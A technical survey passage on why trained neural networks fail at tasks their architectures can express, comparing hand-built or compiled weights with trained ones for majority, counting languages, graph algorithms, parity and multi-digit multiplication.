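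The target is the majority over a hidden subset S of the d bits, whose size k is a fixed proportion of d. The claim covers any differentiable model that makes a polynomial number of gradient queries, even with exponentially many examples. The model receives its gradients from an "oracle", an intermediary that is supposed to return them with a small error. The conclusion is that, for large d, the mean squared error stays close to 1, the error of a model that always outputs 0.

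The proof follows the argument for parities and depends on different targets being uncorrelated. At one step, Chen and colleagues treat the product of two majorities as a fair coin toss, which is correct for parities but wrong for majorities that share bits. For example, the majority over bits 1, 2 and 3 agrees with the majority over bits 1, 2 and 4 on three quarters of inputs. Bits 1 and 2 are equal half of the time, and then they decide both votes. When they differ, bits 3 and 4 decide the votes, which agree half of the time. If two large subsets each contain half of the bits and overlap by chance, their majorities agree on about two thirds of inputs.

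A linear model is enough to contradict the conclusion. With 30 bits and a hidden subset of 15, each relevant bit agrees with the answer about 60% of the time, and each irrelevant bit 50%. If all weights start at zero, the first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the correlation between its bit and the answer. A thousand examples are enough to separate the relevant bits from the others almost every time. Further steps reduce the mean squared error to about 0.34, or about 0.36 for large subsets, far below 1. A threshold unit with equal weights on the relevant bits then computes the function exactly.

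Another problem is that the oracle, as Chen and colleagues define it, returns the average gradient over all possible subsets whenever the true gradient differs from that average by at least ε. It therefore withholds the gradients that carry the most information about S, including those the linear model needs, whereas ordinary training does not filter gradients this way.

Chen and colleagues report no experiments. Hahn and Rofin successfully trained transformers to compute the majority of all bits at lengths up to 30, and they cite others who found good length generalisation on this task. These experiments do not directly test Chen and colleagues' claim, because majority over all the bits is easier than majority over a hidden subset. But Chen and colleagues' proof has a false step, and a simple model contradicts its conclusion, so the proof gives no reason to think that gradient descent fails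 on majority.

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

For some problems in scientific computing, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved that accurate and stable networks exist but that no algorithm, including gradient descent and randomized methods, can compute them from the data to the desired accuracy. In some of these cases, no algorithm can obtain K correct digits with a probability above one half, although an algorithm can obtain K − 1 digits with enough data.

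These results rely on the fact that computers receive real numbers only as approximations. Suppose an algorithm has to find the x between −1 and 1 that makes a·x as small as possible, and it can read any finite number of digits of a. The answer is −1 if a is positive, 1 if a is negative, and any x if a is zero, so an answer always exists. When a is zero, the algorithm reads only zeros, but at some point it has to stop and output an x. A slightly positive or slightly negative number could have the same digits up to that point, and the algorithm would output the same x for it. No x is close to both −1 and 1, so the algorithm is badly wrong for at least one such number.

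Training can have the same instability when a tiny change in the data greatly changes which network is best. No training method can then learn the task, even though the architecture can express it. The theorems cover classes of problems that include such unstable data sets, and the main examples are reconstructions from measurements, as in medical imaging. They don't imply that a language model's arithmetic mistakes, where the data are exact symbols, have this cause.

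### From long inputs to a model of fixed size

Every model in use has a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length, and the TC⁰ bound rules out nothing at a fixed length. Merging a million swaps in pairs takes twenty rounds, so a transformer with forty layers would have two layers for each round. The bound does not determine whether its vectors are wide enough. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers may solve such problems easily when n is small, but also that practical transformers use fixed precision, which is stricter than the O(log n) bits in their proof. A real network may therefore have difficulty at lengths where the theorem does not rule out success.

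Impossibility proofs also tend to concern perfect performance. The theorem on graph diameters shows that the network must fail on some graph, but not how common such graphs are. Ye and colleagues' edge-counting networks were good enough for a user who needs 99% accuracy on random graphs, but useless on chains.

The 3^L limit is more useful for diagnosis than the asymptotic results, because it gives a number that an experimenter can compare with a particular network. None of these theorems gives a comparable number for a large language model with dozens of layers and weights of both signs. The most direct evidence that such a model fails at a task because of its training would be a set of weights of the same size that does the task.

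## Networks built by hand and compared with trained ones

For a small network, researchers can find such weights without any training. They work out what each unit has to compute, set the weights accordingly, and check that the network does the task without error. A compiler, a program that translates other programs, can also produce the weights. The practice is at least thirty years old. *Spec2Weights* (2026) cites networks from 1994 whose designers turned known rules into starting weights and then trained the networks. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes how language models have more recently begun to write the weights of other networks directly.

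Besides proving that its design can express the task, a hand-built network gives researchers a fixed point for judging the training. Let θ* be the hand-built weights, θ̂ the weights that training found, and J the training loss, including any penalty on the weights. If the trained network is worse at the task, comparing the two losses helps to explain why:

- If J(θ*) is lower than J(θ̂), the search missed a solution that has a better score.
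- If J(θ*) is higher than J(θ̂), the objective gives a worse network the better score, and a stronger optimiser will not help.
- If the two are equal, the training data do not single out the right solution.

In the earlier exclusive-or examples, the search failed for the tanh network that started at zero, and the data were insufficient for the network that learned "or" from three inputs. A counting task provides an example of a faulty objective.

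### A counter inside an LSTM

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb. A program generates each string at random, stopping with probability 0.3 before each a and then adding the matching b's. The network reads the string one symbol at a time and outputs probabilities for the next symbol. During the a's, the best it can do is give the correct probabilities. From the first b onwards, the only correct prediction is another b until the numbers match, and then the end of the string, so the network has to count to be right at every length.

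The network is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997. It carries a memory vector from one symbol to the next and updates each entry c by the rule

c_new = f·c_old + i·g.

Here g is a proposed change to the memory, between −1 and 1. The gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the gate i sets how much of the change to add. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. The network uses its weights to compute all three values from the current symbol and its previous output.

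Lan and colleagues turned this into a counter using a method that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2018. Both gates stay at 1, and g is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, so the memory entry always equals the number of a's not yet matched by a b. Of the network's three hidden units, one holds the counter and the other two hold constants that help the output layer identify the current part of the string. The output layer only has to detect whether the counter is at zero.

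The difficult part is keeping the gates at 1, because a gate is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum and approaches 1 without ever reaching it. If the sum is 5, the gate is at 0.9933. The memory is multiplied by this number at each symbol, so after 73 more symbols the first a counts for only 0.61. Lan and colleagues therefore used weights of 127, which bring the gate so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1.

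Lan and colleagues then trained networks of the same design in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalties and other settings. They picked the best one by its loss on strings with n from 22 to 71. Its training set had 1,000 strings, 50 of them held back, and the largest n in the set was 21. The network was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. One of its memory entries rose with the a's and fell with the b's, but the count drifted.

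On test strings with every n from 1 to 1,500, the trained network predicted 77.3% of the predictable symbols correctly, and the hand-built one predicted all of them. Lan and colleagues state that the hand-built network is correct for any n. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, this holds only until n reaches about 16.8 million, because adding 1 to the counter then no longer changes it.

### Why the perfect network does not have the lowest loss

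The training loss in this experiment is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the symbol that came next. The hand-built network has a loss of 0.358. A network that Lan and colleagues trained without a penalty or early stopping reached 0.357, but its test accuracy was only 65.0%.

A wrong network can score better because the training set is a finite sample. After 21 a's, the hand-built network gives another a its true probability, 0.7. But no string in the training set has more than 21 a's, so a network that gives b a probability of 1 at that point fits the sample better. Many small adjustments of this kind bring the loss below that of the true probabilities.

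Engineers usually try to prevent such overfitting with a penalty on large weights. The L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and the L2 penalty adds λ times the sum of their squares, where λ sets the strength. These penalties raise the hand-built counter's loss far above that of the best trained network. At λ = 0.1, the two losses are about 250 and 17 with L1, and about 37,200 and 42 with L2. A single weight of 127 contributes 16,129 to the sum of squares.

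The network with 65.0% accuracy has both a lower cross-entropy and smaller weights than the hand-built one, so it has the lower loss at every penalty strength λ, including zero. Weights of 20 instead of 127 would also make the hand-built network's gates round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, but its sum of squared weights would still be about twenty times that of the trained networks.

Lan and colleagues propose a different objective, minimum description length. Imagine that a sender has to transmit the training strings to someone who doesn't have them. The sender first transmits the network, and then the strings in a code based on the network's predictions, in which a symbol with probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The objective is the total,

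|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits for the network and |D:H| the number of bits for the data given the network. Memorising an accident of the sample lowers the second term, but it pays off only if it saves more bits there than it adds to the first.

To count the bits in |H|, they write every weight as a fraction. The weight +2/5 becomes

1 11010 1110101.

The leading 1 is the plus sign. In the next group, 11 shows that the number has two binary digits, 0 is a separator, and 10 is the number two. The last group encodes five in the same way, as 111, 0 and 101, which brings the total to 13 bits. By the same method, the weight 127, or 127/1, takes 19 bits, but 0.401, or 401/1000, takes 41. The code therefore penalises weights for being specific, whereas L1 and L2 penalise them for being large.

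By this measure the hand-built network scores 3,920 and the best trained network 5,880, although their cross-entropy is practically the same. Lan and colleagues also varied the weights along random directions and looked for the lowest loss nearby. The hand-built network had the lowest loss under description length. Under L2, a network with 99.87% accuracy had the lowest loss, and under the strongest L1 penalty, it was a network that made no correct predictions.

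The search of nearby networks is weaker evidence for description length than it appears. Almost any random change to a weight turns a short fraction into a long one, so a network with simple weights tends to be a local minimum whether or not it does the task. The comparison with the trained network is more informative, but it covers one language and a few networks. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that other networks could have a shorter description and worse performance.

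### Starting the search at the solution

If a search starts at a perfect network and moves away from it, the problem cannot be that the search failed to find that network. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, applied this idea to six artificial languages. Two require matching counts (aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ), and two consist of correctly nested brackets, one with a single kind of bracket and the other with two. The others are nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) and a toy English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language they had a small recurrent network that outputs the true probabilities.

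The experiments used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of networks, changes them at random and discards those with worse scores. In the main experiment, it could change the weights and add or remove units and connections. In another, the population started as copies of the perfect network and only the weights could change. Runs without a penalty limited each network's description length to three times that of the perfect network.

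The table gives the test gap, which is how far the final network's cross-entropy on test strings lies above the theoretical optimum, in percent.

| Language | Free design: no penalty | Free design: L2 | Free design: description length | Weights only: no penalty | Weights only: L2 | Weights only: description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 13.0 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
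| One kind of bracket | 15.1 | 10.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 12.5 | 21.3 | 2.0 | 19.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Nested sums | 7.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 21.3 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Toy English | 39.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 38.4 | 39.3 | 0.8 |

A gap can be slightly negative because the test sets are finite. L1 did better than L2 in every free-design search, but its gap for toy English was still 12.6%.

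In the toy English run without a penalty, the final network encodes the training strings in 90 fewer bits than the perfect network does, but it is far worse on new strings. Describing it takes 2,625 bits, compared with 870 for the perfect network. A search that minimised description length would have rejected it, because it saves only 90 bits on the data and takes 1,755 more bits to describe.

With a fixed design, the gaps nearly disappear for the three languages that need only counting. For the other three, they remain large without description length, and the L2 gap for toy English grows. Added units and connections therefore caused some of the gaps in the free-design search, but changing the weights alone was enough to produce large gaps on the harder tasks.

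Some of these percentages depend on an arbitrary choice. Several networks gave a correct symbol a probability of zero, which makes the cross-entropy infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced those zeros with 10⁻¹⁰. The replacement affects all the free-design results for toy English, including the one for description length.

The comparison also favours description length in one respect. The perfect networks for at least three of the languages came from searches that used this objective, so it is less surprising that later searches using it kept them. The toy English and nested-sum networks are a fairer test because Abudy and colleagues built them by hand. In the free-design search for toy English, the search using description length replaced the perfect network with one whose description was less than half as long and which did slightly worse on new strings.

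Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from the perfect weights for the three counting languages. Cross-entropy on the test strings rose slightly in every run. For the language with one kind of bracket, the gap went from 0.8% to 1.0% without a penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1. The perfect weights are therefore not a minimum of these objectives, but without a penalty gradient descent hardly moved away from perfect behaviour in 1,000 passes through the data.

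### When the search misses the solution

Other designs fail because gradient descent can't get started. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), a language model called Astra designed small networks to play games and wrote their weights. These networks solved 89% of episodes on new levels. Networks with the same connections, trained from ordinary random weights, solved 1%. Many of them had no gradient at the start because their units switch abruptly, like the threshold units in the exclusive-or example. Others diverged during training.

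The same training methods did teach another network of fixed design to solve 95% of the starting positions it had trained on, but it solved only 11% of episodes on new levels. The optimiser had found weights that fit the examples, but the examples did not determine what to do on new levels. The same set of games therefore led to either a search failure or a data failure, depending on the network.

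### Graph algorithms and the case for shallow solutions

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, propose a general rule for predicting which solutions training is likely to miss, based on three graph algorithms. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of the starting node, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can, then goes back to the last junction and tries another branch. Bellman-Ford finds the shortest routes from a starting node by repeatedly checking whether adding an edge to a known route gives a shorter route to the next node.

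Saldyt and Kambhampati compiled breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford into graph attention networks with only about 500 weights. In these networks, each node has a vector and updates it at each step by attending to its neighbours. The vector has four numbers, which for Bellman-Ford are the distance so far, whether the search has reached the node, the previous node on the route and the node's own label.

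They also trained larger networks, with at least 128 runs per algorithm, on graphs of up to 16 nodes. Accuracy was about 99% for all three algorithms at the sizes used in training. On larger graphs, it averaged 94.8% for breadth-first search, 86.6% for Bellman-Ford and 11.8% for depth-first search.

Their explanation is that gradient descent learns shallow parallel algorithms best. They mean algorithms in the class NC, which extends NC¹ by letting circuit depth grow as any fixed power of log n. Breadth-first search is in NC because a machine can process all nodes at the same distance from the start at once. Each move in depth-first search depends on which nodes the earlier moves visited, and theorists conjecture that no NC algorithm can reproduce the search.

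Saldyt and Kambhampati tested two other differences between depth-first and breadth-first search. Training normally includes traces, which are records of the algorithm's intermediate steps, and those for depth-first search are longer and more complicated. When the researchers lengthened the breadth-first traces by adding one neighbour at a time, accuracy on larger graphs was still 92.9%. Simplifying the depth-first traces left accuracy at 11.7%. Without any traces, accuracy was 98.7% for breadth-first search and 16.5% for depth-first search.

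These controls make trace length and complexity unlikely explanations. They don't show that the failure on depth-first search is a failure of training, because Saldyt and Kambhampati present no compiled network for that algorithm. The high accuracy on small graphs shows that the design has weights that work at those sizes, but it may have none that work on larger graphs. Saldyt and Kambhampati call their hypothesis preliminary, and three algorithms are a narrow basis for it.

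Their compiled networks also differ slightly from those in the main training runs because they have an added table of biases, with one entry for each pair of nodes, which fixes the graph size. Strictly speaking, they are proof only of what the modified design can express at that size.

The smallest networks allow a more direct comparison. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks the same size as the compiled ones from 1,024 random starts. With their modifications to the design, the Bellman-Ford networks averaged 74.4% accuracy and the best reached 88.8%, although a compiled network of this size computes the algorithm exactly. When they started from compiled weights and trained further, average accuracy fell to just over 80%. The outcome depended heavily on the order of the training examples.

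A network could reach good accuracy without having learned the intended algorithm. The trained breadth-first networks predicted the algorithm's intermediate steps well only at the beginning, and their attention patterns soon diverged from those of the compiled version.

### Two programs for parity

Compilers also exist for transformers. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose basic operations select positions, combine their values and apply a function at each position, matching the parts of a transformer. Tracr (2023) translates RASP programs into transformer weights. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and compiler that also allow loops, by applying the same layer repeatedly.

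Shaw and colleagues used it to compare different solutions to parity. One program goes through the string from left to right, one bit per layer, and flips its answer whenever it reads a 1. It needs seven rules, such as "if the position to the left is finished and has odd parity, and this bit is 1, the result is even". Using one layer per bit also avoids the extreme precision that parity requires of transformers with a fixed number of layers. The other program uses attention to count all the ones in a single layer and then looks up whether that number is odd. It needs a separate rule for each possible count, which came to 31 rules for their training set.

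The training strings had up to 20 bits and the test strings 21 to 40. Both compiled programs were 100% correct. Transformers trained only on inputs and answers behaved like the counting program with its rules cut off at 20. They could handle somewhat longer strings, but not strings with more ones than any in training. This happened even when they had enough repeated layers to run the step-by-step program on every training string.

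Both programs give the right answer on every training string, so the data do not distinguish between them. Training produced behaviour that matches the program with more rules but fewer layers, which fits Saldyt and Kambhampati's hypothesis. This also counts against the idea that transformers learn the shortest program, at least if length means the number of ALTA rules.

Shaw and colleagues worked out when a training set leaves parts of a program undetermined. They call a program minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change some output during a run on that set. If a program isn't minimal, some of its compiled weights have no effect on the training examples. In the counting program, the rule for 25 ones never applies to strings of 20 bits. The examples provide no reason to learn it, and an L1 penalty pushes its weights towards zero.

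If the program is minimal and the penalty is weak enough, its weights are a local minimum of the loss with respect to each weight separately. This result covers only the small network that processes each position, and it assumes training on the program's intermediate steps. It doesn't guarantee that training will reach the minimum.

They tested this by training that part of the transformer on the intermediate steps of each program, which specified the program to learn, and compiling the rest. When trained on the steps of the left-to-right program, which is minimal for their training set, the network was correct at all tested lengths. When trained on the steps of the counting program, it still failed on larger numbers of ones, because the training strings never used the rules needed for them.

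Shaw and colleagues found a similar gap on SCAN, a benchmark that requires a network to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their compiled program solves every example, using up to 512 layers. Trained transformers with up to 256 layers in each of their two halves generalised poorly, and adding layers did not help. The compiled transformers omit layer normalisation, so the compiled and trained designs are similar but not identical.

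### Would more data move the optimum?

Lan and colleagues argue that more data would not have helped their trained networks. One objection is that as the sample grows, its frequencies approach the true probabilities, and cross-entropy is lowest for a network that outputs exactly those probabilities. The hand-built counter does this, so with unlimited data and no penalty, no network could have a lower loss than it does.

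The counting task, however, would need an enormous amount of data. The probability that a random string has at least 73 a's is 0.7⁷³, or about one in 200 billion. A network that fails from n = 73 onwards therefore does almost as well on any realistic sample as one that never fails. Ten times as many strings would extend the longest one by only six or seven a's. The 3,360 configurations included training sets of up to 10,000 strings, and the network that Lan and colleagues selected was trained on 1,000.

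Choosing longer strings on purpose would be far more effective than drawing more of them at random. The experiment did not test this, so it does not support the broader claim that no change in the data could help.

More data also don't reduce the influence of the L1 and L2 penalties in this set-up, because the cross-entropy is an average and the penalty doesn't depend on the number of strings. Under description length, the bits needed to encode the data grow with the sample while the bits needed to encode a given network stay fixed, so a larger sample can justify a more complicated network. For two kinds of bracket, Abudy and colleagues' free-design search replaced the perfect network with one that took 252 fewer bits to describe but needed about 9 more bits to encode the 500 training strings. If that 9-bit difference grew in proportion to the number of strings, the perfect network would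 give the shorter total description beyond about 14,000 strings.

The main practical problem with using description length as a training objective is that gradient descent can't minimise it. Changing a weight from 0.4 to 0.401 increases its description from 13 bits to 41, and a slightly different change could give almost any other length, so an optimiser has no useful slope to follow. Abudy and colleagues ran each genetic search on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, for networks that take a few hundred bits to describe. Their gradient descent runs finished on a personal computer in less than an hour.

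Even if an objective gives the right network the best score, that network may therefore still be hard to find. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) extends description-length objectives to transformers, using weights compiled through ALTA. Abudy and colleagues suggest looking for smooth approximations that gradient descent can handle. L1 and L2 are smooth, or nearly so, and engineers already use them as stand-ins for simplicity, but on the counting task they penalise the large weights that keep the count from drifting.

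## Multi-digit multiplication: one architecture trained in different ways

Researchers can train the same design again with a different method instead of building a network by hand. If the new method works, suitable weights exist and training can find them. Researchers have done this for four-digit multiplication, using a transformer small enough to analyse in detail afterwards.

### Working out 8331 × 5015

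Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero. Then a = 8331 has a₀ = 1, a₁ = 3, a₂ = 3 and a₃ = 8, and b = 5015 has b₀ = 5, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0 and b₃ = 5. The product of a_i and b_j belongs in column i + j of the answer, so the sum for column k is

s_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i·b_j.

Adding the carry from the previous column gives the running sum, ĉ_k = s_k + r_{k−1}. Its last digit is the answer digit c_k, and the digits before it form the next carry, r_k.

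| Column k | Products | s_k | Carry in | Running sum ĉ_k | Digit c_k | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
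| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 41,779,965.

Column 3 is the only one whose own products involve all eight input digits, and its carry depends on the six products in the columns before it. The higher digits depend on even more products, because carries accumulate, but the low digits of the factors rarely affect the leading digits of the answer. For example, any number from 8300 to 8399 times any number from 5000 to 5099 gives an eight-digit answer that begins with 4. The middle digits have no such shortcut. Changing 8331 to 8332 gives 41,784,980, which has the same first three digits as before but changes c₄ from 7 to 8 and c₃ from 9 to 4.

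### Three recipes for the same network

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on such products. (A layer's heads are parallel attention computations, each with its own weights.) It started from random weights and read and wrote all numbers with the lowest digit first. The training set had 80,800 examples, about one in a thousand of all pairs of four-digit numbers.

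A network trained in the ordinary way, on only the factors and the answer, got about 1% of products right. About 81% of its digits were correct, so a typical answer had one or two wrong digits. It stopped improving after 13 epochs (passes through the data) and was no better after 60. Accuracy on the training examples was also about 1%, so overfitting was not the problem. The error had to come mostly from the design or from the search for weights, which Bottou and Bousquet call approximation error and optimisation error.

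The second recipe is implicit chain-of-thought training. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the idea, and Bai and colleagues used a simpler version from Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. At first, each training example includes worked steps between the question and the answer. For 8331 × 5015 they are:

- 8331 × 5 = 41,655
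- 8331 × 10 = 83,310, subtotal 124,965
- 8331 × 0 = 0, subtotal 124,965
- 8331 × 5000 = 41,655,000

After every epoch, the researchers deleted another eight tokens from the start of the steps, until none remained and the network had to answer directly. By then, its inputs and loss were the same as in ordinary training. After 13 epochs, the network solved all 1,000 test problems.

The third recipe shows no worked steps but adds a second loss. During training, two heads in the second layer each feed an extra linear unit, whose output z should equal the running sum for the digit that comes next. With L_LM for the ordinary loss and λ for the strength of the addition, the total is

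L = L_LM + λ · average of (z − ĉ_k)²,

where the average covers both heads and all eight digits. For 8331 × 5015 the targets are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. This network reached 99% accuracy. The extra units do not contribute to the answer, so they are unnecessary after training.

Two layers and four heads are therefore enough for four-digit products, and the failure of ordinary training was a limit of the trained network. With a perfect score on 1,000 problems, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, so the result meets a standard such as "99% correct" but does not prove that the network gets all 81 million pairs right. The successful network almost certainly has a lower loss on the ordinary training examples than the failed one, so ordinary training missed a better solution. After ordinary training, a larger network with 12 layers and eight heads again got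 about 1% of products and 80% of digits right.

Bai and colleagues do not report repeated runs of ordinary training from different starting weights, so its failure rate is unknown.

### Where ordinary training stalls

Bai and colleagues also tracked the loss for each answer digit. In ordinary training, the losses for c₀, c₁ and c₇ fell almost to zero right away, and the loss for c₂ fell later. The losses for c₃ to c₆ levelled off at high values, although these digits still produced gradients. With the running-sum loss, the network again learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, then c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅.

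Their explanation is that ordinary training settles in a local optimum where the middle digits lack connections to distant inputs. They did not test why the loss does so little to move the network out of it. One possible reason is that each answer digit is only the last digit of a sum, so, as with parity, a network gains little from getting part of the sum right.

Suppose a network handles everything in column 3 correctly except a₁·b₂, which it ignores. Its best guess is that this product ends in 0, which is true for 27 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Getting the other three products and the carry right therefore raises its accuracy on c₃ from little more than 10% to only 27%. Its predictions of the running sum s₃, by contrast, improve with each product it learns. The four products involve different digits and vary by similar amounts, so learning any one of them removes about a quarter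 of the squared error in s₃.

An experiment on five-digit factors fits this account. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, tested a one-layer transformer on problems where every digit of the second factor except the first and last was zero. Multiplying by each of these two digits gives a partial result, and the two results overlap only in the middle two columns of the answer. Accuracy was 40% and 29% on the digits in those columns and at least 85% on every other digit. When all five digits of the second factor could vary, accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

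### Inside the successful network

The network that learned from disappearing steps stores information about pairs of digits at earlier token positions. At each position after the first factor, a head in the first layer attends to one digit from each factor. Its output is a weighted average of the vectors for those two digits, which is enough to identify the pair. The second layer can later attend to that position and retrieve the output.

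To write c₂ in the example, the network needs the three products in column 2 and the carry from column 1. The main positions that the second layer attends to are these:

- At b₀, the first layer has paired a₂ with b₀ (3 × 5 = 15).
- At b₂, it has paired a₁ with b₁ (3 × 1 = 3) and a₀ with b₂ (1 × 0 = 0).
- At c₀, which the network has already written, it has paired a₁ with b₀ (3 × 5 = 15) and a₀ with b₁ (1 × 1 = 1).

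The first two positions supply the column sum of 18. The third supplies the 16, which carries a 1, so the running sum is 19 and the digit is 9. Bai and colleagues inferred this scheme from attention patterns averaged over 1,000 test problems, and found similar patterns for the other digits.

Attention patterns show where information could flow, but not whether the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced one input digit at a time with a random one and measured the change in the network's scores for each answer digit. The successful network responded to the input digits that matter for each answer digit. In the ordinarily trained network, the scores for the middle answer digits did not depend on the earlier input digits as they should.

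They also used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's internal vectors to find out what information the vectors contain. The probe predicted the running sum ĉ_k as a weighted sum of the entries in the second-layer vector just before the network writes c_k. For columns 2 to 6, its error was much smaller in the successful network than in the failed one. This mostly redescribes the failure, because a network that had the running sum could get the right digit in one short step. The more informative result is that training a network to predict the running sum made it succeed.

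### Other data, other layouts and larger networks

Bai and colleagues overgeneralise when they conclude that gradient descent on the ordinary next-token loss does not encourage transformers to learn the right long-range dependencies. The same loss has worked with other data. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer network the size of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million weights, on 300,000 products of one- to five-digit numbers, without worked steps. In ordinary notation, it got 8% of four-digit and 1% of five-digit products right. When they padded all numbers with zeros to a fixed length and reversed the digits of the answer, it got 100% of both right.

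The 12-layer network that failed for Bai and colleagues also wrote its answers in reverse, and its factors all had the same length. The outcomes therefore probably differ because of other parts of the training setup. Shen and colleagues used more examples, many of them with short factors, and trained for 300 epochs.

Shen and colleagues also trained a network on factors of up to 15 digits. It was almost perfect up to 12 digits and got 84% of products right when both factors had 15. This result helps to interpret a failure reported by Deng and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 Small to multiply without intermediate steps by removing the steps gradually. Their method raised its accuracy on nine-digit factors from 0% to 99%, but accuracy on 11-digit factors fell to zero once no steps remained. Shen and colleagues' network was the same size and learned to multiply 11-digit factors directly. The padding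 makes the two layouts different, but 12 layers are evidently enough for multiplication of that length.

Deleting a token from the steps changes the loss abruptly, so Deng and colleagues had to reset the optimiser each time to keep training stable. Accuracy on seven-digit products was lower without the reset or with twice as many deletions per epoch.

The evidence that size does not help also comes from a single training recipe. Deng and colleagues report that, after ordinary training on ten times as many examples as Bai and colleagues used, GPT-2 Small got 29% of four-digit products right. For MathGLM, a family of models trained for arithmetic, they list 80% with 100 million weights and 95% with two billion. A larger network may therefore help with a suitable training recipe, although it did not help with the one that Bai and colleagues tested.

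Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% by changing both the training data and the network. They reversed the answers, included more easy problems with a one-digit second factor, and added layers to a one-layer network. Reversing the answers or adding easy problems did not improve the one-layer network's accuracy. More layers alone gave 1.6%, and more layers with reversed answers gave 8.7%. Adding easy problems then brought accuracy to 99.9%. If the networks before and after this last step had the same number of layers, only the data changed, so this is the part of the rise that is evidence about training.

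Reversing the answer's digits is harder to classify. A network that writes the highest digit first must work out all the carries before it writes anything, while one that starts with the lowest digit can reuse what it has written. Under the broad definition, the number format is part of the design, so reversing the digits changes the design.

In a follow-up, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), Qiu, Li and colleagues report 99.6% accuracy for a single-layer network that writes out worked steps and reverses the digits of its answers. One layer is therefore enough for five-digit products if the network may take more passes. Each step must also be small enough to complete in a single pass. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), networks with about 10.6 million weights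 learned to write the partial products but failed when they had to add as many as nine of them at once. Bai and colleagues' worked steps avoid this problem by including subtotals.

Putting a blank token between digits can also greatly improve accuracy. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit products, with the highest digit first and no worked steps. The one network trained without blanks got 1% of products right, while the three trained with blanks got 89%, 80% and 78%. All three learned the middle digits last. The blanks also give the network extra positions for computing and storage, so adding them is again a change to the design in the broad sense.

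Satariyan and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the blank before a digit to hold the carry. They took the vector at that position from one problem and inserted it into another with the same column sum but a different carry. For c₃, inserting it after the fifth of the six layers changed the digit to the one that the new carry implies in 84% of cases. Because the column sums matched, the vector may hold the running sum rather than the carry alone. In either case, the network uses an intermediate result that no one had specified.

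### Is long-range dependency the problem?

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the long-range dependency between digits in multiplication comes from combining two choices: a layout that puts all digits in one line and an architecture that computes each answer digit in a fixed number of steps. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only a few neighbouring digits, so Wei rejects the idea that multiplication is hard because it connects distant digits.

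To support this, Wei built a different combination for binary numbers. Two n-bit factors fill a grid with 2n rows and n columns. In the upper half, the cell in row i and column j starts with the product a_i·b_j, and the lower half starts with zeros. At each step, every value outside the left column moves one row down and one column to the left. Each cell in the left column keeps the remainder of its value after division by two, passes the quotient to the cell below, and adds the values arriving from its neighbours. After slightly more than n steps, the left column contains the answer.

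This is a cellular automaton, a grid in which all cells change according to the same local rule. Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to compute the rule, and rounded every cell to a whole number after each step so that small errors could not build up. Training used factors of two to six bits. The automaton then multiplied every tested pair correctly at lengths of up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,230 decimal digits.

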